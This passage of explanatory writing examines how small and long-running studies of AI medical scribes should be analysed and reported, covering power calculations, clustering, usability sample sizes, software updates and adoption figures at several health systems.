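In the Singapore study, computer time per patient fell for seven of the nine clinicians. The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.18, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. Eye contact rose for eight of the nine (p ≈ 0.04). Consultations got shorter for six of the nine, which is close to what chance would produce.

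The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so a p-value of 0.18 does not show that the scribe failed to save time. Eye contact improved for almost everyone, while the time saving depends more on the statistical model. Even the eye contact result is not overwhelming, because it was one of four outcomes the researchers tested.

Tan and colleagues describe substantial variation between clinicians, with the seven reductions in computer time ranging from 7.9% to 34.6%. Much of that variation could be noise, because each clinician's two sessions had only about nine patients apiece, and a few complicated patients can change a session's average considerably. Judging by the spread of times in the paper, the difference between two such sessions has a standard error of about a minute, which is larger than the average saving of 0.8 minutes. If the scribe had saved every clinician exactly 0.8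 minutes, about two of the nine clinicians would still have appeared to get slower.

The study can't show whether the scribe helped some clinicians more than others, because its model assumed that the effect was the same for all of them. Tan and colleagues write that they designed the model to account for individual variation, but they used random intercepts, which let each clinician start from a different level and so cover only the differences that exist without the scribe.

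This assumption affects the confidence interval, which ran from 0.05 to 1.5 minutes saved. Suppose the true saving varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes, so that some saved about a minute and a half and others nothing. An interval that allowed for this would run from roughly 0.3 minutes lost to 1.8 minutes saved. Tan and colleagues do warn that a model with only nine clinicians may produce too many false positives.

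Statisticians disagree about how to handle this problem. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argue in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that a model should allow for every kind of variation that the study's design makes possible, which here would include variation in the scribe's effect. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) worry in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that this protection against false positives can sacrifice too much statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

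With nine clinicians, the researchers could avoid much of the argument by using a simpler analysis, in which they calculate one difference per clinician and analyse those nine numbers. The spread of the numbers would automatically include any variation in the scribe's effect and chance differences between sessions.

### A sample-size calculation after the fact

Tan and colleagues based their sample size on who was available. They later calculated that 54 consultations in each group would have been enough for 95% power, and noted that their total of 169 exceeded the required 108. They acknowledge that the calculation ignores clustering but call it conservative.

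The sample-size calculation uses a paired t test, which requires each consultation with the scribe to have a matching one without it. The consultations involved different patients, so they were not matched in this way. The corresponding calculation for unpaired consultations requires about 105 in each group, or 210 in total, which is more than the study had. The study paired clinicians instead, but there were only nine pairs. Averaging a whole session removes some noise, so nine pairs of sessions provide more information than nine pairs of consultations, but far less than 54 independent pairs would.

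The calculation also assumed an effect of half a standard deviation, or about 1.3 minutes of computer time. The observed saving was 0.8 minutes, and a study needs more than twice as many participants to detect an effect that much smaller.

In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann did their power calculation before the trial and based it on the number of clinicians. They wanted to detect a change in well-being of 0.44 standard deviations, which earlier research suggested was large enough to matter. (The burnout score later fell by 0.44 points, but the match is a coincidence because points and standard deviations are different units.) With 66 clinicians, a significance threshold of 0.025 and an assumed correlation of 0.65 between a clinician's scores, they had an 85% chance of detecting a change of that size if it was real.

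Under the same assumptions, a simple before-and-after study would need only about 40 clinicians. The Wisconsin trial needed more, partly because it also had to separate the scribe's effect from changes over time. A before-and-after study with nine clinicians could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large as the one the trial was designed to detect, even with the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

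A power calculation made before a study is only as reliable as its assumptions, though. In the most cautious scenario that van Linschoten and colleagues simulated before the Dutch study, GPs spent an average of 1.75 minutes per consultation on notes and the scribe cut that by a quarter. Under those assumptions, three GPs with ten consultations each gave 99% power.

The minimum of three GPs is so low because the simulated GPs differed only in how long they took over their notes to begin with, and the scribe helped all of them in the same proportion. If a third of real GPs got no benefit, a study of three would include none of those GPs 30% of the time, and in those cases it would make the scribe look better than it is. Van Linschoten and colleagues aimed for at least ten GPs from five practices so that the results would apply more widely, and recruited 12.

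### No harm in 307 consultations

A small study can show even less about rare harm. Knoll and colleagues did not report following up patients, but suppose they had checked all 307 consultations and found that nobody came to harm. By the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit for its true rate is about 3 ÷ n.

The rule works because at a rate of 3 ÷ n, the chance of seeing no events in n consultations is about 5%. For 307 consultations, the limit is 3 ÷ 307, or about 1%. A GP who sees 25 patients a day could therefore harm one every four working days, and a study the size of Babylon's might still record no harm. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 consultations without harm.

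Clustering weakens the evidence further, because some harm depends on the clinician. A GP who reads every line will catch most dangerous errors, while one who signs drafts unread will catch none. If all five GPs in a study were careful readers, up to 45% of similar GPs could still be careless, and recording another thousand consultations by the same five would not lower that limit. The limit comes from the exact calculation, because the rule of three is too crude for such small numbers.

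### Where a small study does well

Small studies are still useful because researchers need to see a problem only once to prove that it exists. They can often find problems more easily by watching a few people closely than by collecting a little data from thousands.

In the Dutch study, one GP said that summarising a consultation was part of their clinical reasoning, and that a scribe could take it away. Two of Babylon's interviewees had made a similar point. These few remarks can't show how common the problem is, or whether it leads to worse decisions. But activity logs don't record it, so a researcher who had only logs would probably never think to investigate it.

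Dutch GPs also reported that the scribe was awkward to use for referrals, because they had to finish the summary while still discussing the plan with the patient. Summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages. Developers can act on reports like these without knowing whether a problem affects 5% or 15% of visits. The Wisconsin pilot exposed the drop in coding accuracy early enough for the team to change its note template before the trial began.

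Small studies can also reveal different ways of working. In Babylon's mock consultations, GPs copied the whole generated note and then edited it about two-thirds of the time, and otherwise picked out individual statements. Software that only allows copying the whole note would frustrate those who prefer to pick statements. GP A's extreme result skews the average, but it is useful here because it shows that at least one doctor could build a note around the scribe's text almost every time, and researchers could ask how.

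The 307 consultations are more useful for finding faults than for estimating averages. If a fault depends on the patient or the conversation and affects one consultation in 50, it would almost certainly appear at least once in 307. A fault that affects only certain clinicians is much easier to miss. The live test included three "sketchers", one "doodler" and one "touch-typer", but nobody who normally memorised the consultation or took notes on paper. If one clinician in ten works in one of those two ways, a random group of five will include none of them 59% of the time.

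### Are five users enough?

Software designers often say that five users are enough for a usability test. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised the idea in 2000, based on a formula that he had published with Thomas Landauer in 1993:

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

Here, n is the number of users and L is the chance that one user will reveal a given problem. L averaged 31% in the projects that Nielsen and Landauer studied. At that rate, five users would find about 84% of the problems, and each additional user would mostly run into problems already found.

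How many problems five users reveal depends on how likely each user is to meet a given problem. Jared Spool and Will Schroeder tested shopping websites in 2001 and estimated that the first five users had found only 35% of the problems. Their users chose what to buy and took different routes through the sites, so they met different faults. Using a scribe in a live clinic is closer to this than to a short test with fixed tasks, because every patient brings a new conversation. If a problem affects one clinician in ten, a study with five clinicians has only a 41% chance of revealing it, and researchers would need 18 clinicians to raise that chance to 85%.

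A group of five can also do much worse than average. In 2003, Laura Faulkner tested 60 users and repeatedly drew random groups of five from the results. The groups found about 85% of the problems on average, as Nielsen would have predicted, but one group found only 55%. Every group of ten found at least 80%. A team that tests only five people can't tell whether its group missed an unusually large share of the problems.

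Nielsen advised running several small tests and fixing the software between them, which is more sensible than the slogan. Babylon did something similar in its three preparatory rounds, and learned that GPs disliked the live transcript before anyone had to build it. Five users are a good number for that kind of work if more rounds will follow. They are too few to show that a scribe has no serious faults, and the formula is not a method for estimating how much time a scribe saves or what share of doctors will use it.

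### What a small study should report

Small studies can help readers most by publishing a row of results for each clinician, as Knoll and colleagues did. Each row should give the number of eligible consultations and how many of them used the scribe. If the study makes a comparison, the row should also give the results with and without the scribe. Readers can then recalculate the average without the heaviest user. If a row could identify someone, the researchers can leave out details such as age and specialty.

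Percentages are a poor way to describe five people. Knoll and colleagues report that by the last mock consultation, 40% of their five GPs were using one style of working with the scribe, 35% another and 25% a third. Neither 35% nor 25% of five is a whole number. Perhaps some GPs mixed styles, but a count such as "two GPs did this" would have been clearer.

Researchers should explain how they found the clinicians and how many others they could have chosen, as Tan and colleagues do. Researchers should also report failures, as Patterson and colleagues do in the Canadian study. Each resident's first successful transcription produced a draft that needed more than an hour of editing, so the residents gave up and recorded no time. Without this disclosure, readers would not know that the comparison of 17 visits excludes the scribe's two worst results.

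Any confidence interval should reflect the number of clinicians, and the paper should state whether the analysis allowed the scribe's effect to vary between them. The paper should also report the ICC. An estimate from five or ten clinicians will be imprecise, but researchers planning a larger study can combine several such estimates.

For each fault, the report should give the number of clinicians who encountered it, the number of consultations it affected and what happened next. It should include faults that only one person noticed, because researchers are most likely to miss these in a larger study. If the small study is a pilot for a trial, the researchers should also decide beforehand what results would make them change or abandon the plan, as the 2016 CONSORT guidance on reporting pilot trials recommends. Otherwise, they could easily go ahead just because five clinicians said they liked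 the scribe.

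## Do results hold as clinicians and software change?

Babylon's GPs ignored the drafts in their first sessions, but three weeks later all five were copying from them. A one-week test of the same scribe would have led to a different conclusion. A year-long test might have produced different results again, because clinicians learn, some stop using the scribe while others use it more, and the vendor keeps changing the software. By the time a paper is published, clinicians may no longer be using the version it describes.

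### Learning, leaving and updating

Clinicians need time to learn what to say aloud and which visits suit a scribe. In the roughly 15-week Wisconsin pilot, 20 clinicians spent 21 fewer minutes a day on notes in the last two weeks than in the first two (95% confidence interval 3 to 38 minutes). The team was also improving the training and templates, so practice may explain only part of the change. In Hawaii, Harvey and colleagues excluded the first month from their analysis to give clinicians time to learn. This gives a better picture of routine use, but a hospital planning a launch would also want to know how the first month went.

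The average time saved can rise even if no clinician saves more time, because those who benefit least may stop using the scribe. Suppose a scribe saves 50 clinicians three minutes a note and another 50 nothing, for an average of 1.5 minutes. If half of the second group stop using it, the average among the remaining users rises to two minutes. Surveys have the same problem when fewer people answer later rounds. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that burnout at Mass General Brigham fell from 52.6% before the scribe to 30.7% after 84 days. The fall seemed to last, but the 84-day comparison covers 192 people, down from 265 at 42 days.

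Software changes are harder for researchers to see. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 of a trial as in week 2, because the vendor updates it and fixes bugs without notice. Users can also change how it works. In the Canadian palliative care study, Patterson and colleagues had the residents revise their instructions to the scribe after each visit.

An update can also change what the logs record. *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* (Moura, Mishuris and colleagues, 2026) compared three products at Mass General Brigham. Abridge's scribe began as a separate application and later became part of the EHR. As in the Chicago study, the EHR logs did not record any editing in the separate application, so moving that editing into the EHR could make the scribe look slower even if it took no longer.

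All three kinds of change could explain a rise in clinicians' ratings at Quirónsalud, a Spanish hospital network that built its own scribe. Clinicians rated their experience at 4.9 out of 10 in May 2025 and 5.7 in July. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* interprets the rise as a sign of maturation, but the network updated its speech recognition and language models during the study. The May survey also went to clinicians with more than 20 scribe consultations and the July survey to those with more than 50, so clinicians who disliked the scribe and soon stopped using it were less likely to receive the second survey. Only 15% of invited clinicians replied in May and 8% in July.

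### How Wisconsin watched for sudden changes

The Wisconsin team could not stop the vendor from changing the scribe, so it tracked time in notes, work outside working hours and utilisation to detect the effects of any changes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes this monitoring.

Every two weeks, analysts took the latest month of data and compared its first two weeks with its last two. If some clinicians had the scribe and others were still waiting for it, the analysts compared the changes in the two groups. If time in notes rises by 20 minutes a day in both groups, for example, the clinics may be busier. If it rises only among clinicians with the scribe, there may be a problem with the software or how they use it. Once everyone has the scribe, analysts can only compare clinicians with their own earlier results, so it is harder to tell whether a change came from a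 bad update or a busy season.

The team flagged any statistically significant change, then carried out a root-cause review that included discussions with the health system's operational leaders. To limit false alarms, the analysts made the test stricter as the number of comparisons grew. The pilot had 13 overlapping windows. With three measures in each, there would be 39 tests, and a change would need a p-value below about 0.0013 to be flagged.

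Such a strict test can miss important changes, especially with only 20 clinicians. In the four weeks around a change to the note template, time in notes rose by an estimated 26 minutes a day, more than the 22 minutes the scribe later saved in the trial. But the confidence interval ran from a 3-minute fall to a 55-minute rise, so the increase was not statistically significant. The estimates for work outside work and utilisation were also too uncertain to be flagged.

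The team also set a minimum acceptable utilisation of 48%, three standard deviations below the mean, and used it to help decide who should have a licence for the scribe. They probably calculated this threshold from the variation in a group average. Individual clinicians varied far more, so three standard deviations below their mean would be less than zero, and nearly a quarter of them could fall below 48% without anything unusual having happened. Utilisation below the threshold is therefore a reasonable prompt to offer a clinician help, but a poor reason to take away their licence.

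### The missing list of diagnoses

The most serious problem in the pilot came from a change to the note template. Wisconsin's standard note had automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician entered during the visit, including those attached to orders and prescriptions. The list reminded clinicians to write something to support each one. When the team introduced the scribe, it removed the list to simplify the template, expecting the scribe's assessment and plan to cover the same diagnoses.

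Diagnostic coding accuracy (how well the codes matched the note) then fell from 79% to 35%. Professional coders found the drop by reviewing 797 visits by 17 clinicians. Some diagnoses in the visit list had no support in the note, which could lead an insurer to reject the claim. Others were in the note but missing from the list, or were more specific in one than in the other.

The team restored the list as a block of text that refreshed automatically, and gave clinicians further training. Accuracy returned to 80%. Because the team made both changes at once, the pilot can't show how much each contributed to the recovery, but the template is the obvious explanation for the original fall.

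Comparing drafts with recordings would probably not have revealed this fault. If a doctor discusses a patient's knee pain and also renews a prescription for high blood pressure without saying so, the scribe can summarise the conversation perfectly and still leave the blood pressure diagnosis without support. Researchers therefore need to follow some visits from the conversation to the signed note, the orders and the bill. They should repeat this whenever a template changes, even if the scribe has not.

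The three automatically monitored measures did not include coding accuracy, so coders had to check it themselves, which took almost 600 hours. For the larger trial, the team built a language model to do the first check. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores, but it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes it should have found. A model used for monitoring can also change, so a sudden drop in its scores might come from a change in that model instead of the scribe.

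### Vanderbilt gives everyone access at once

Wisconsin introduced its scribe to small groups of volunteers, whereas Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to Microsoft's scribe all at once, on 15 January 2025. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) covers the period from the launch to the end of March.

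On the first day, 233 clinicians used the scribe. More than 1,000 had tried it by the end of February, but growth then slowed, and the total on 31 March was 1,223, about half of those with access. Clinicians used the scribe for 20.1% of all clinic and emergency visit notes in the last week, up from 4.2% in the week before the launch, when only pilot users had it. If users and non-users wrote similar numbers of notes, users wrote roughly 40% of theirs with the scribe.

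Vanderbilt did not require training. Most clinicians taught themselves from a website, and 15 live online sessions drew only 25 participants in total. The help desk received 34 requests about the scribe, so the launch put little strain on technical support. Clinicians may have had difficulties they didn't report, because someone who finds a tool awkward can just stop using it. By the end of March, 191 of the 1,223 users had not opened the scribe for at least 30 days.

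Wright and colleagues used a survey and clinic visits to find out why some clinicians made limited use of the scribe. Some had Android phones, which the scribe did not support, and others did not know it was available. Among those who had tried it, some found editing its drafts took longer than their usual method, and some thought patients with many problems were too complicated for it. The paper does not report how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell whether an Android version would have helped more than better drafts.

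The survey looks much more favorable on its own. Of the 209 clinicians who answered, 91% (190) said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe. Those 190 were less than 8% of the clinicians with access, and the survey went only to clinicians who had used the scribe.

### After six months or more

Longer studies show that many clinicians keep using scribes, but their figures have very different denominators.

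| Health system | Time since launch | Reported use | Clinicians left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 11 weeks | 20% of visit notes | None |
| Quirónsalud, Spain | 16 months | 31% of outpatient visits | None |
| Inova emergency departments, Virginia | About a year | 77% of active users had the scribe write over 40% of their notes | Those who never started or had stopped |
| Cleveland Clinic | A year | 70% of eligible visits | Those who had used it fewer than 50 times |

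Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, report the Cleveland figure in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. Clinicians there had to complete training before they got access, and 4,826 of the 6,130 eligible clinicians used the scribe at least once. That is a much larger share than at Vanderbilt, and the training may have helped, but the two health systems used different products and counted over different periods. A clinician who stopped using the scribe after ten visits would not lower Cleveland's 70%.

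Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* that clinicians at Inova used the scribe for fewer than 9% of notes in the main study, which ended in June 2025. By early 2026, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users and only 20 had dropped out. The 77% in the table is a share of the active users, or about 156 people, which is 38% of all the clinicians. Even so, figures from 2025 alone would have greatly underestimated use in the following year.

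Other places have lost more users. Of the 7,147 clinicians who had ever used the Spanish scribe, 4,397 used it in December 2025, though some of the others may have been on holiday or left the network. In the UK survey by Derksen and colleagues, 136 of the 376 GPs who had ever used a scribe had stopped, on average more than six months earlier. Their most common reasons were a lack of support from their practice (32%) and legal worries (28%). Only 10% cited a lack of benefit, and 65% intended to use a scribe again. A fall in use can therefore reflect a practice's policy more than the quality of the drafts.

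The evidence on consultation time is more limited. In Spain, consultations with the scribe were longer than those without it at first, shorter in the summer of 2025, and about the same length by the end of the year. A three-month study could have reported any of these results, depending on when it began. The averages also combine experienced and new users of the scribe, since more than 750 clinicians joined in June 2025 alone.

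Kaiser Permanente reports that 7,260 doctors in Northern California used scribes in almost 2.6 million visits between October 2023 and December 2024, saving nearly 16,000 hours, or about 22 seconds per visit. The heaviest users saved the most time, and the gap between them and other doctors grew over time, though they may be the doctors the scribe suited best. The organisation also changed vendors after a ten-week pilot, so the pilot's results come from a product its doctors no longer use.

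At Stanford's emergency department, the unadjusted saving was about 65 seconds per patient in the first eight months. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reported a similar adjusted saving of 73 seconds over a longer period. The similarity is encouraging, but the periods may overlap and the methods differ. Moura and colleagues found that the differences between the three products they studied were similar at three, six, nine and twelve months. They did not compare the products with using no scribe, so their study can't show whether any of them kept saving time.

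At Inova, Kashiouris and colleagues compared each clinician's notes with and without the scribe and found no clear time saving, as editing took about the same time. Clinicians did finish their scribe notes earlier, by 8.6 hours in the first pilot and 3.6 hours after the wider launch. This drop is weak evidence that the benefit faded, because the pilot figure comes from two or three clinicians and 205 notes. None of these longer studies kept a randomly assigned group without a scribe, which would be the best way to tell whether a saving lasts.

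### What to record along the way

A study should report the scribe's name and version and the date of every known update. If the vendor won't disclose updates, researchers could run the same set of mock consultations through the scribe each month and compare the drafts. They would need several drafts of each consultation, because a language model can produce different text from the same recording.

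A study should also include copies of the templates and instructions, with the dates they changed. Inova introduced a new template at the same time as its scribe. Clinicians who typed their notes also used the new template, so comparing their notes with the scribe's helps to separate the scribe's effect from the template's. But Inova had designed parts of the template to match the scribe's output. If that made the template awkward to type into, the comparison would favour the scribe.

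Researchers should report how much training clinicians received and whether it was compulsory. They should also ask clinicians about their experience with other scribes. Many participants in the English Midlands had used a second product, and Cresswell and colleagues note that this may have influenced how they used and judged the one being studied.

Researchers should record when and why clinicians stop using the scribe, and include everyone who was given access in at least one reported average. They should also record each clinician's start date, which can help separate the effects of learning from those of a software update. If clinicians who started in January and those who started in April all become faster in their second month, they are probably learning. If both groups suddenly slow down in the first week of June, researchers should ask the vendor what changed.
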